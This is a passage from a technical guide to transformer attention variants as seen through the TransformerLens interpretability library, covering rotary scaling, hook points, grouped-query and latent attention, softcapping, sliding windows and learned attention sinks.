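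NTK-by-parts, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, define precisely, slows only the pairs that need it. Let L be the original maximum length and s the factor by which it should grow. A pair with frequency θ makes r = Lθ/2π full turns in L tokens. Its new frequency is

$$\theta' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta}{s} + \gamma\,\theta, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha} \;\text{ limited to } [0, 1]$$

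Pairs that make more than β turns keep their frequency, pairs that make fewer than α turns slow down by a factor of s, and the rest slow down by a factor between 1 and s.

Llama 3.1 uses this method with L = 8,192, s = 8, α = 1 and β = 4. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each head has 64 pairs and the rotary base is 500,000. By the formula, 29 pairs keep their original frequency, 29 drop to one eighth of it, and 6 fall in between. A pair that makes exactly two turns in 8,192 tokens would have γ = 1/3 and slow to 5/12 of its original frequency.

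TransformerLens calls this method NTK-by-parts, as Peng and colleagues do. OLMo-core, the Allen Institute's training code, calls it stepwise scaling and exports it to Hugging Face's format as "llama3" (*Source code for olmo_core.nn.rope*). Someone adding a model has to recognize that all three names refer to the same formula.

The base must also match the original model's. HookedTransformer uses 10,000 unless the configuration sets another value. For Llama 3.1 8B, that default would make the slowest pair complete a circle in about 54,000 tokens instead of 2.6 million, before any rescaling. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a corrected base for Llama 3.1 and support for NTK-by-parts under version 2.8.1, and TransformerLens fixed Llama's rotary embeddings again in version 2.15.1.

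**YaRN.** OLMo 3 uses YaRN, which combines this kind of rescaling with a change to the attention scores. Peng and colleagues found that multiplying the scores by a constant improved predictions on extended texts. They recommend multiplying each rotated query and key by a factor of 0.1 ln(s) + 1. For s = 8 this factor is about 1.21, which multiplies every score by about 1.46. Implementations apply the factor to the tables of sines and cosines, so the attention code doesn't need to change. In TransformerLens, the setting `yarn_attention_factor` holds this factor. It defaults to 1, which has no effect, so the converter has to supply the right value.

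The published formula and the code also treat the middle pairs differently. In the formula, γ grows linearly with the number of turns. OLMo-core and TransformerLens, which follows Hugging Face here, instead find the pairs that make about 32 turns and about 1 turn, and vary the blend linearly with pair number between them. With OLMo-core's defaults (base 500,000, s = 8, L = 8,192) and a head of width 128, the blend runs from pair 18 to pair 35. The code reduces pair 26 to 59% of its original frequency, while the formula with α = 1 and β = 32 would reduce it to 27%. A library has to copy the code to reproduce OLMo 3, because the model was trained with the code's frequencies.

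**Two bases in Gemma 3.** Gemma 3 uses a base of 10,000 in its local attention layers, which make up most of the model, and 1,000,000 in its global layers. The 4-billion-parameter version also divides the frequencies in its global layers by 8. In that version, the middle pair of dimensions in a head completes a full rotation in about 630 tokens in a local layer and about 50,000 in a global layer. Slower rotations would be of little use in the local layers, which attend back at most 1,024 tokens in the configuration that OpenTau, a robotics library, uses for this version.

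In the TransformerLens source code published on May 9, 2026, HookedTransformer loses this separation when it extends its tables for a long prompt. It recalculates the whole table with the global base, so the error affects every position, not only the new ones. In a local layer, the rotation should add an angle of 1 radian between the middle pairs of two tokens 100 places apart, but after the extension it adds only 0.1. The new table stays in memory, so one overlong prompt would change the model's results on all later, shorter prompts until the researcher reloads the model.

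### Hook points before and after the rotation

In a model with rotary embeddings, each attention layer has two hook points for queries and two for keys. The first pair, `hook_q` and `hook_k`, comes directly after the multiplication by W_Q and W_K and the addition of the biases. The second pair, `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, comes after the rotation. Some models, such as Gemma 3, also normalize queries and keys between these two points, so the vectors at the two points differ by more than a rotation.

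To reproduce the attention scores, a researcher needs the rotated versions. For head 7 in block 5 of a Pythia model:

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in")
q = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_q"][0, :, 7]   # [position, d_head]
k = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_k"][0, :, 7]
scores = q @ k.T / model.cfg.attn_scale
```

Apart from the mask, this matches hook_attn_scores. With hook_q and hook_k instead, the same code would give the scores the tokens would have if they were all at the same position.

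The choice matters even more for activation patching. Suppose a researcher copies the query of a token at position 10 into another prompt, at position 14. If they patch it in at hook_q, the model rotates the query for position 14. If they patch it in at hook_rot_q, the query keeps its rotation for position 10, so the model computes attention as if every key were four tokens closer than it is. Either experiment can be useful, depending on what the researcher wants to test.

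*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, illustrates the difference between removing position and changing it. The model predicts the amino acids of a protein, which usually begins with methionine, and one attention head helps it predict methionine at the start. Rotating that head's query for a position inside the protein misaligned the query and key and weakened the head's attention to the start marker. Removing the rotation only took away a helpful signal. Removing it from the smallest set of components that could predict the starting methionine on its own made that set predict methionine at every position.

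During text generation, HookedTransformer stores the unrotated keys of earlier tokens and rotates all of them again at each step. hook_k therefore receives only the newest token's key, while hook_rot_k receives the keys of all tokens so far. Peng and colleagues recommend storing unrotated keys for methods that adjust the frequencies as the text grows, because each adjustment changes the rotation of every stored key.

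TransformerBridge keeps all four hook points at these places, according to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention` module. It gets the sines and cosines from the Hugging Face model's own rotary module, and a wrapper called RotaryEmbeddingBridge adds hook points to that module.

### A different query-key matrix for every distance

In GPT-2, a researcher can study what a head attends to without running the model. Leaving out the biases, the score between two tokens is

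$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,u_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

so a single matrix, W_Q W_K^T, determines how well any two residual-stream vectors match after normalization. Elhage and colleagues call this the QK circuit. With RoPE, the rotation comes between the two weight matrices:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\,(W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^{\top})\,u_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

With RoPE, a head has a separate QK matrix for each distance between tokens, up to the longest distance the model can handle. HookedTransformer's attn.QK shortcut returns W_Q W_K^T for every model, without the rotation. In a model that uses RoPE, this is the matrix for distance 0, which only describes how a token attends to itself. As *RoVE* (2026) notes, the OV circuit remains one fixed matrix, because RoPE changes which tokens a head attends to, not what it copies from them.

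The matrices for different distances are closely related. Let the columns of W_Q for pair p be a and b, and those of W_K be c and d. The pair's contribution at distance Δ is then

$$\cos(\Delta\theta_p)\,(a c^{\top} + b d^{\top}) + \sin(\Delta\theta_p)\,(a d^{\top} - b c^{\top})$$

The two matrices in parentheses don't depend on Δ. A fully rotated head of width 64 has 32 pairs of dimensions, and so 64 of these fixed matrices. The head's matrix for any distance is a weighted sum of them, with weights determined by the distance.

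For some heads, the distance-0 matrix may be a good approximation anyway. Barbero and colleagues found that the slow pairs in Gemma 7B's queries and keys were, on average, much longer than the fast ones. A pair's length limits how much it can contribute to the score. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns by only 0.01 radian over 100 tokens, which hardly changes its contribution. But the averages come from ten short Shakespeare quotations, and individual heads differ greatly. The distance-0 matrix reveals almost nothing about the behavior of a head that uses the fast pairs to attend to the previous token. Researchers have to check which pairs a head relies on before they trust attn.QK.

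*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) recovers a single matrix by moving the rotation into the token vectors. If W_Q has full rank, there is always a vector whose unrotated query equals the rotated query of the original token, and the same goes for keys. After this substitution, W_Q W_K^T gives the correct score at every distance, so the paper can use one method on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The token vectors now depend on position, however. The substitution works well for tracing a head's behavior on a particular prompt, as the paper does, but less well for describing a head from its weights alone.

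In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention scores by splitting them into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to have a recognizable meaning. They describe the method for attention without RoPE and expect it to extend to the common variants, though with RoPE the score also depends on positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

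Two other ways of encoding position avoid this difficulty. GPT-2's learned position vectors are part of the residual stream, so the single QK matrix already covers them, and any layer can read the position from the stream. The disadvantage is that the table has a fixed number of rows, and GPT-2 has no vector for a 1,025th token. ALiBi, which the BLOOM models use, adds nothing to the residual stream and leaves the queries and keys alone. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance:

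$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} - m_h\,(i - j)$$

Each head has a fixed slope m_h. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the first head subtracts 5 from the score, which cuts that token's weight relative to the current token's by a factor of about 150, while the last head subtracts 0.04. Unlike RoPE, ALiBi always gives nearer tokens more weight when the content matches equally well. A head's attention scores are also easy to describe, with one QK matrix for content and one number for distance.

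## Grouped-query attention and other ways of sharing keys and values

When a transformer generates text, each new token attends to the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The model stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache gets large for long texts. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, with 32 query heads per layer, each of width 128. If every head had its own key and value, each layer would store 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens would take up 4 GiB across all 32 layers.

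Llama 3 8B needs only a quarter of that, because each layer has 8 key heads and 8 value heads. Query heads 0 to 3 share the first key head and value head, heads 4 to 7 share the second, and so on. This is grouped-query attention (GQA), which Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023, according to Keras' *GroupQueryAttention*. Oakland University's lecture page *Grouped Query Attention (GQA)* describes the loss in quality as negligible.

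Query head h uses key-value head g = ⌊h/4⌋, which is h divided by 4 and rounded down. Leaving out the rotation of queries and keys, the attention formulas become

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{q^h_i \cdot k^g_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^g_j$$

The queries still differ from head to head, so the layer has 32 separate attention patterns.

### Repeating the shared heads

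Analysis code written for GPT-2 relies on each head having its own key matrix and value matrix. For Llama 3 8B, HookedTransformer stores only 8 of each, as `_W_K` and `_W_V`. When a researcher reads `W_K`, the code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) repeats each stored matrix four times and returns 32, one per query head, so `attn.W_K[6]` is the key matrix for query head 6, as in GPT-2.

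The forward pass computes keys and values from the 8 stored matrices, then repeats the resulting vectors to make 32 just before they are used. *Added Grouped Query Attention to scaled_dot_product_attention API* describes the same repetition in PyTorch's basic attention routine, while PyTorch's faster flash-attention routine avoids making the copies.

A setting called `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, which TransformerLens added in version 2.6.0, makes the forward pass use the repeated matrices from the start. It then computes every key and value four times. The predictions stay the same, apart from possible rounding differences, but the keys and values take four times as much memory. The setting is off by default. For Llama 3 8B, the shapes are:

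| Quantity | Default | Ungrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights `_W_K`, `_W_V` | [8, 4096, 128] | [8, 4096, 128] |
| Exposed weights `W_K`, `W_V` | [32, 4096, 128] | [32, 4096, 128] |
| `hook_q` | [batch, position, 32, 128] | [batch, position, 32, 128] |
| `hook_k`, `hook_v`, `hook_rot_k` | [batch, position, 8, 128] | [batch, position, 32, 128] |
| `hook_attn_scores`, `hook_pattern` | [batch, 32, position, position] | [batch, 32, position, position] |
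| `hook_z` | [batch, position, 32, 128] | [batch, position, 32, 128] |

With the default setting, the exposed weights have 32 heads but the key and value activations have 8, so the same index can mean different things. To reproduce the scores of query head 7, a researcher has to divide the head number by four for the key:

```python
q = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_q"][0, :, 7]
k = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_k"][0, :, 7 // 4]   # key head 1
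```

Code written for a model without GQA would use index 7 for both the query and the key. In Llama 3 8B, that selects the key shared by query heads 28 to 31, and the script runs without an error. From query head 8 onward, the index is out of range and the script crashes, which makes the mistake easier to notice.

The order of the copies matters too. PyTorch's `repeat_interleave` puts the four copies of each head next to one another (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on), which is the order Llama needs. Its `repeat` function would instead repeat the whole sequence of 8 heads (0, 1, 2, ..., 7, 0, 1, 2, ...). Both give 32 matrices, but with `repeat` only query heads 0, 10, 21 and 31 would get the right key.

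`W_K` creates new copies each time it is read, so setting `attn.W_K[6]` to zero changes a temporary tensor and leaves the model as it was. The edit has to go to `attn._W_K[1]`, and it affects heads 4 to 7.

TransformerBridge doesn't repeat the weights. Its `W_K` and `W_V` keep only the 8 key-value heads, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, so a script that reads `attn.W_K[6]` gets a different matrix after a move from HookedTransformer to the bridge. The bridge's code for the QK and OV shortcuts also combines these weights directly, with no visible step that repeats them (TransformerLens defines both shortcuts in the main bridge class). Since 32 query matrices can't pair up with 8 key matrices, it is safer to repeat them by hand for a GQA model:

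```python
W_K = attn.W_K.repeat_interleave(4, dim=0)   # [32, 4096, 128]
QK = attn.W_Q[6] @ W_K[6].T                  # [4096, 4096]
```

This gives the query-key matrix for distance 0, as in other models with rotary embeddings.

### Replacing one key changes four heads

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether query head 6 attends to the word "Paris" because of its key. In GPT-2, they could replace that head's key at the position of "Paris" and see whether the prediction changes. In Llama 3 8B, query heads 4 to 7 share the key at index 1 of `hook_k`, so if replacing it changes the prediction, any of the four could be responsible. Replacing a value has the same problem, because all four heads move the same value vector, even though they may attend to the token to different degrees.

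Ungrouping separates them:

```python
model.set_ungroup_grouped_query_attention(True)

def replace_key(k, hook):
    k[:, 10, 6] = new_key    # position 10, query head 6 only
    return k
```

A researcher can also change a key for head 6 alone by leaving the heads grouped and running the model twice. In the first run, they replace the shared key and save head 6's scores from `hook_attn_scores`. In the second, they leave the key unchanged and insert only those scores. For a value, they can do the same with `hook_z`. This takes an extra run but no extra memory for keys and values. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists methods for several optional hook points in TransformerBridge, but none for ungrouping.

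Whether to separate the heads depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. Heads 4 to 7 always share the same keys in the model, so changing the keys for only one of them creates a state that no prompt could produce. That is acceptable for measuring how much one head contributes. Changing all four heads together makes more sense for testing what happens when the stored information about "Paris" changes.

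Grouping also affects comparisons between heads. The OV matrices of heads 4 to 7 all start with the same W_V, so they read the same 128 directions of the residual stream and differ only in what they write. This similarity comes from the architecture and isn't evidence that the four heads learned similar functions in training.

### The parameter count

HookedTransformerConfig calculates a model's size, `n_params`, from its dimensions. It counts the attention weights in one layer as

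$$4 \times d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}} \times n_{\text{heads}} = 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 128 \times 32 \approx 67.1 \text{ million}$$

The factor of 4 stands for W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which have the same size in GPT-2. In Llama 3 8B, W_K and W_V are only a quarter as large as the others:

| Weights in one layer | Formula | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| W_K | 16.8 million | 4.2 million |
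| W_V | 16.8 million | 4.2 million |
| W_O | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Total | 67.1 million | 41.9 million |

Over 32 layers, the formula counts about 800 million weights that don't exist. The error is easy to miss because `n_params`, which also includes the feed-forward layers, comes to 7.8 billion, close to the 8 billion in the model's name. But TransformerLens excludes embeddings from `n_params`, and without them the model has only about 7.0 billion parameters.

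This matters for a researcher who plots some behavior against model size. The formula is right for Pythia models, which have no shared keys, but it overstates the size of Llama 3 8B by 12%. Both HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge have a separate property, `n_params_total`, that gives the actual number of parameters, including embeddings.

### Normalizing queries and keys

Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 apply RMSNorm to queries and keys before comparing them. Google's *Gemma explained* reports that Gemma 3 adopted this in place of Gemma 2's softcapping, which limits the attention scores directly, and became more accurate and faster.

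Gemma 3 normalizes the queries and keys of each head separately, but all the query heads in a layer share one weight vector, and all the key heads share another. If all the weights were 1, every query and key would have a length of about √d_head, so no attention score could exceed √d_head. In the 4-billion-parameter version, with heads of width 256, that limit would be 16. The learned weights can raise or lower this limit.

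In OLMo 2, the mean in the RMSNorm formula covers the queries of all heads at once. A small example with two heads of width 2 shows the difference. All weights are 1:

| | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query before normalization | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Normalized per head (Gemma 3) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Normalized together (OLMo 2) | (1.19, 1.59) | (0.12, 0.16) |

Normalizing per head removes the tenfold difference in length, while normalizing together keeps it.

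In HookedTransformer, both versions of the normalization come after `hook_q` and `hook_k` and before the rotation. In OLMo 2, changing one head at these hook points therefore affects the others. If a researcher sets head 0's query to zero at `hook_q`, the mean in the example drops, and head 1's normalized query grows from (0.12, 0.16) to (1.2, 1.6), which makes head 1's scores ten times larger. Replacing a head's query at `hook_rot_q`, after the normalization, changes that head alone. In Gemma 3, changing a head's query at either `hook_q` or `hook_rot_q` doesn't affect the other heads' queries.

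Ungrouping doesn't work with OLMo's version of key normalization in a model that shares keys. TransformerLens's code for these models creates one normalization weight for each coordinate of the stored key heads. Ungrouped keys have more coordinates than there are weights, so multiplying the two fails.

Normalization also makes `attn.QK` less informative. Besides the rotation, the shortcut leaves out the normalization's learned weights and its division by the lengths of the query and key. Dividing by the query's length scales all of a token's scores equally, which makes its attention more or less concentrated but keeps the ranking of the earlier tokens. The key's length varies between earlier tokens, so dividing by it can change which one gets the most attention.

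### Compressed keys and values in DeepSeek

GQA still gives each layer ordinary keys and values, but fewer of them. DeepSeek went further in its V2 model with multi-head latent attention (MLA). In *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*, McCormick (2025) explains that MLA is meant to reduce how much data the hardware has to read from memory to compute attention.

For each token j, the layer first computes a short vector c_j, called the latent, from the normalized residual stream u_j. It then expands the latent into separate keys and values for every head:

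$$c_j = \text{RMSNorm}(u_j W_{\text{down}}), \qquad k^h_j = c_j W^h_{K}, \qquad v^h_j = c_j W^h_{V}$$

The model only has to store the latent. It doesn't even have to rebuild the keys, since the score can be rearranged:

$$q^h_i \cdot (c_j W^h_K) = \big(q^h_i\, (W^h_K)^{\top}\big) \cdot c_j$$

The right-hand side transforms each new query once and compares it directly with the stored latents. Rotary embeddings would prevent this, because the rotation between the query and W_K would differ for every distance. DeepSeek therefore adds a short second part to each key that carries the rotation and is shared by all heads.

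In DeepSeek-V3, the latent has 512 numbers and the rotated part has 64, so each layer stores 576 numbers per token. Llama 3 8B stores 2,048, although it has only 32 query heads compared with DeepSeek-V3's 128.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) doesn't fit the canonical weight shapes, because no single matrix turns the residual stream into a head's key, and queries go through their own compression and expansion. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention` module therefore provides no `W_Q`, `W_K` or `W_V` and directs researchers to the separate matrices. Multiplying the compression matrix, the normalization weights and the expansion matrix gives a partial substitute. The vectors it produces have the right direction for every token but the wrong length, because the product leaves out the normalization's division.

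The bridge adds two hook points for the latents, `hook_q_latent` and `hook_kv_latent`. Replacing a token's key-value latent changes the keys and values of every head in the layer, whereas replacing a shared key in Llama 3 8B affects only four heads. Although the bridge is a wrapper, it has to reimplement DeepSeek's attention step by step to place its hook points.

Some familiar names refer to different quantities here:

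| Hook point | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_k` | Key before rotation | Complete key, after expansion and rotation |
| `hook_rot_k` | Complete key after rotation | Only the rotated part of the key |

In DeepSeek-V3, a script that uses `hook_rot_k` to reproduce the scores would miss most of the key. It should use `hook_k` for the key and `hook_q` for the query.

MLA blocks also lack `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input`, which in an ordinary block let a researcher change the residual stream that feeds only the queries, only the keys or only the values. In MLA, keys and values both start from the same compression, so neither has a separate input to change. The bridge uses a separate class for these blocks, `MLABlockBridge`, which leaves out all three names. According to TransformerLens, this makes their absence clear to anyone reading the model's adapter.

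### Sharing across layers in Gemma 4

Google's Gemma 4 extends sharing from heads to layers. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes how later layers in the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, reuse the keys and values of earlier ones. Each layer still computes its own queries. The idea is older than Gemma 4, but Raschka writes in *kv sharing* that Gemma 4 is the first popular architecture in which he saw it.

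This breaks an assumption that every model so far has satisfied, namely that an attention layer reads all tokens at the same depth. Suppose layer l reuses the keys of an earlier layer m. Leaving out normalization of the queries and keys, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u^{(l)}_i\; W_Q^{(l)}\, R_{i-j}\, \big(W_K^{(m)}\big)^{\top} \big(u^{(m)}_j\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The query comes from the residual stream at layer l, but the key and value come from the stream at layer m. Information added to token j's residual stream from layer m onward therefore can't reach other tokens through attention in layer l. A researcher tracing how information travels between tokens has to rule out those paths, which would exist in GPT-2. Replacing a key in layer m also changes the attention in every later layer that reuses it.

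*Feat/gemma4 adapters* (pull request 1385, by huseyincavusbi), a proposed addition to TransformerLens, would let TransformerBridge load Gemma 4 models, whose layers differ within a single model. Some layers reuse keys and values from other layers and have no key or value matrices, so `hook_k`, which TransformerBridge normally attaches to the output of the key matrix, has nothing to attach to. Other layers have a key matrix but no value matrix, because they use one projection for both. Changing that projection's output can affect both where a head attends and what it moves. Gemma 4 also normalizes each head's values, so the OV circuit, like the QK circuit, leaves out a division that normalization performs.

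The proposal treats these parts as optional and leaves the attention computation to Hugging Face's code. It also uses a special block class that drops the same three input hooks as MLABlockBridge. The request was still open on June 22, 2026. A maintainer had noticed that the 31-billion-parameter model repeated itself in the test logs, with phrases such as "expensive and expensive", and asked whether Hugging Face's own generation did the same. If it didn't, the fault would be in the bridge. The contributor had tested that model without a Hugging Face reference, so the results didn't show whether the bridge was at fault.

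## Attention softcapping, sliding windows and sinks

A GPT-2 head turns queries and keys into attention weights by scaling their dot products, masking later tokens and applying the softmax. Newer models add steps in between, and the order of the steps determines what a researcher sees at the two attention hook points, `hook_attn_scores` and `hook_pattern`.

### From dot product to attention weight

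HookedTransformer's attention code, which TransformerLens published in May 2026, works in this order:

1. It divides the dot product of query and key by `attn_scale`, which is √d_head unless the configuration sets another value.
2. If the model uses softcapping, it squeezes the score into a fixed range.
3. If the model uses ALiBi, it subtracts the penalty for distance.
4. It sets the score to −∞ for every token that the query may not attend to.
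5. It passes the scores through `hook_attn_scores`.
6. It applies the softmax.
7. It passes the weights through `hook_pattern` and uses them to average the values.

For example, the third token of a prompt in Gemma 2 2B might have the dot products below. The heads have width 256, so the code divides each dot product by 16. Gemma 2 has a cap of 50 and no position penalty.

| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 (current) | Token 3 (later) |
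|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1,600 | 1,280 | 160 | 1,440 |
| After scaling | 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| After the cap | 48.2 | 46.1 | 9.9 | 47.3 |
| After the mask (`hook_attn_scores`) | 48.2 | 46.1 | 9.9 | −∞ |
| After the softmax (`hook_pattern`) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0 |

No hook point exposes the first three rows, but a researcher can compute them from `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`. The −∞ entries need care because the average of a tensor that contains them is −∞.

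The two hook points give different results when a researcher wants to stop a head from attending to a token. Setting token 0's weight to zero at `hook_pattern` leaves the other weights as they are, so they add up to only 0.11 and the head's output shrinks. Setting its score to −∞ at `hook_attn_scores` makes the softmax redistribute the weight, and token 1 gets almost all of it:

```python
def block_first_token(scores, hook):
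    scores[:, 7, :, 0] = float("-inf")   # head 7 can't attend to token 0
    return scores
```

This function also affects token 0, which has no other token to attend to. Its whole row is now −∞, so its softmax is undefined. HookedTransformer replaces the undefined weights with zeros, so head 7 moves nothing to that position.

TransformerBridge has the same two hook points, but TransformerLens documents the bridge's `hook_pattern` without a batch dimension. With that shape, `pattern[0, 7]` would give head 0's weights for the query at position 7, instead of head 7's full pattern for the first prompt. Printing the shape before indexing helps avoid selecting the wrong weights.

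Models also differ in how they scale attention scores. Gemma 2 27B has heads of width 128 but divides by 12 instead of √128 ≈ 11.3. Stanford's Mistral models, which are variants of GPT-2, divide the scores by the layer's number, counting from one, in addition to the usual scaling. For ALiBi models with a joint query-key-value matrix, TransformerBridge has a class that adds the position term before scaling, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*. HookedTransformer adds it afterwards. The order has to match the original model's because scaling shrinks a penalty that has already been added. In a head of width 64, a penalty of 5 would become about 0.6.

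### Softcapping

Softcapping replaces a score s with

$$s' = c \cdot \tanh(s / c)$$

where c is the cap. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result lies between −c and c. Gemma 2 uses a cap of 50 for attention scores and 30 for the output logits. With a cap of 50, a score of 10 becomes 9.87, which is hardly a change, but a score of 100 becomes 48.2.

The cap keeps the order of the scores but brings large ones much closer together. In the example above, tokens 0 and 1 have scores of 100 and 80 before the cap. The cap raises token 1's weight from about two billionths to 0.11.

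HookedTransformer applies the cap before the mask. If it applied the mask first, the cap would turn the masked scores from −∞ into −50. Later tokens would then get a tiny attention weight instead of zero, or a larger one if the permitted tokens also had scores near −50.

If a converter omits the cap, the model works normally as long as attention scores stay small. With larger scores, each query typically puts nearly all its attention on one token, according to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*. The setting is called `attn_logit_softcapping` in Hugging Face's configuration and `attn_scores_soft_cap` in TransformerLens, where it is off by default, so the converter has to copy the value from Hugging Face.

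**Splitting a capped score.** Before the cap, an attention score is linear in the key, so if the key is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of their contributions. Methods that attribute attention to particular features or earlier layers depend on this linearity, which the cap removes.

Suppose that two parts of a key contribute 60 and 40 to a score of 100:

| Parts present | Score before the cap | Score after the cap |
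|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 48.2 |
| Only the first | 60 | 41.7 |
| Only the second | 40 | 33.2 |

The capped scores of the separate parts add up to 74.9, but the capped score of their sum is 48.2. Measuring each part by removing it doesn't work either, because removing the first part lowers the capped score by 15.0 and removing the second lowers it by 6.5, which add up to less than half of it.

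A researcher can still split the score before the cap and then apply the cap to the total. For small changes, the slope of the curve gives a good approximation:

$$\frac{ds'}{ds} = 1 - \left(\frac{s'}{c}\right)^2$$

At a score of 10, the slope is 0.96, so the cap makes little difference. At a score of 100, the slope is 0.07. A gradient-based method would therefore assign little importance to anything in the key, although removing either part entirely has a clear effect.

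The cap on the output logits causes the same problem for methods that split a logit into contributions from each layer. It changes the probabilities but not which token is most likely. Logits of 25 and 20 would normally make the first token about 150 times as likely as the second. Gemma 2's cap reduces them to 20.5 and 17.5, which makes the first token only about 20 times as likely. Adding the same number to every logit before the cap also changes the probabilities, which affects one of the library's weight-processing steps.

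### Sliding windows

In a layer with a sliding window of w tokens, the query at position i may attend to the key at position j only if

$$i - w < j \le i$$

For five tokens and a window of three, this gives a mask in the form of a band:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | ✓ | | | | |
| Query 1 | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Query 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Query 3 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
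| Query 4 | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

HookedTransformer builds the band by taking the ordinary triangular mask and removing everything too far below the diagonal. Each layer stores its own mask, with one row and one column for every position up to the maximum length. The mask takes 64 MiB per layer at 8,192 tokens and would take 16 GiB at gpt-oss's maximum of 131,072, so it makes sense to start with a shorter maximum and let the code extend the mask if a longer prompt arrives.

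**Off-by-one errors.** A window of three could mean the current token and two earlier ones, or the current token and three earlier ones. TransformerLens's attention code uses the first meaning, though a comment in it describes local attention as reaching back `window_size` tokens, which suggests the second. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, counts only the tokens before the current one, so a window of 3 to the left covers four tokens. Code that calls it has to subtract one from a window defined as in the table.

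This mistake has no effect on a prompt that fits inside the window. If the window should be 4,096 tokens, a test on a few sentences can't detect that it is one token too long, or even that it is missing.

**Local and global layers.** Many models use a sliding window only in some layers, called local layers, while the others, called global layers, attend to the whole text. HookedTransformer's `attn_types` setting labels each layer "local" or "global". Hugging Face's configurations have a similar list, `layer_types`.

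MaxText, Google's library for training language models, defines the attention pattern for OpenAI's gpt-oss as one local layer followed by one global layer. In Gemma 3, layers 5, 11, 17 and 23 are global and 85% of the layers are local, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. These numbers fit the 1-billion-parameter version, which has 26 layers.

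| Model | Repeating pattern | Window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1 global, 1 local | 256 |
| Gemma 2 | 1 local, 1 global | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 local, 1 global | 512 |
| OLMo 3 | 3 local, 1 global | 4,096 |
| gpt-oss | 1 local, 1 global | 128 |

The list has to start with the right attention type. In a model that alternates between local and global layers, shifting the list by one swaps the two types throughout. In Gemma 3 the list also determines which rotary base each layer uses, so a mistake changes the results even for short prompts.

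A local layer's attention pattern is exactly zero outside the band, but distant tokens can still have influence through multiple layers. With a window of three, a token can receive information from two positions back in one layer and pass it on in the next, so two local layers reach four positions back. A global layer in between can carry the information any distance.

### A learned sink in gpt-oss

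The softmax makes an attention head's weights sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant to it. Ordinary models often put the unused attention on the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction between the query bias, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position vectors, and the key matrix. Models that lack one of these three still develop a sink, so none of them is necessary.

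A sliding window can drop the first tokens, which act as attention sinks. MIT HAN Lab found that models produced gibberish in long conversations once these tokens dropped out of memory. The lab's solution, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens and slides a window over the rest. It remained stable for more than 4 million tokens.

In gpt-oss, the sink is part of the architecture. Each head h has one learned number b_h, which enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token:

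$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum over m covers the tokens that the query may attend to. The sink has no value vector, so the weight it receives adds nothing to the head's output.

For example, a query might have scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens, in a head whose sink also has a score of 2:

| | First token | Second token | Sink | Sum over real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
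| Ordinary softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | none | 1.00 |
| With the sink | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The sink doesn't change the ratio between the two real tokens. It multiplies the head's whole result by 0.58. In general, this factor is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b_h - \ell_i}}, \qquad \ell_i = \ln \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$$

If all the scores are far below b_h, the factor is close to zero and the head is practically off.

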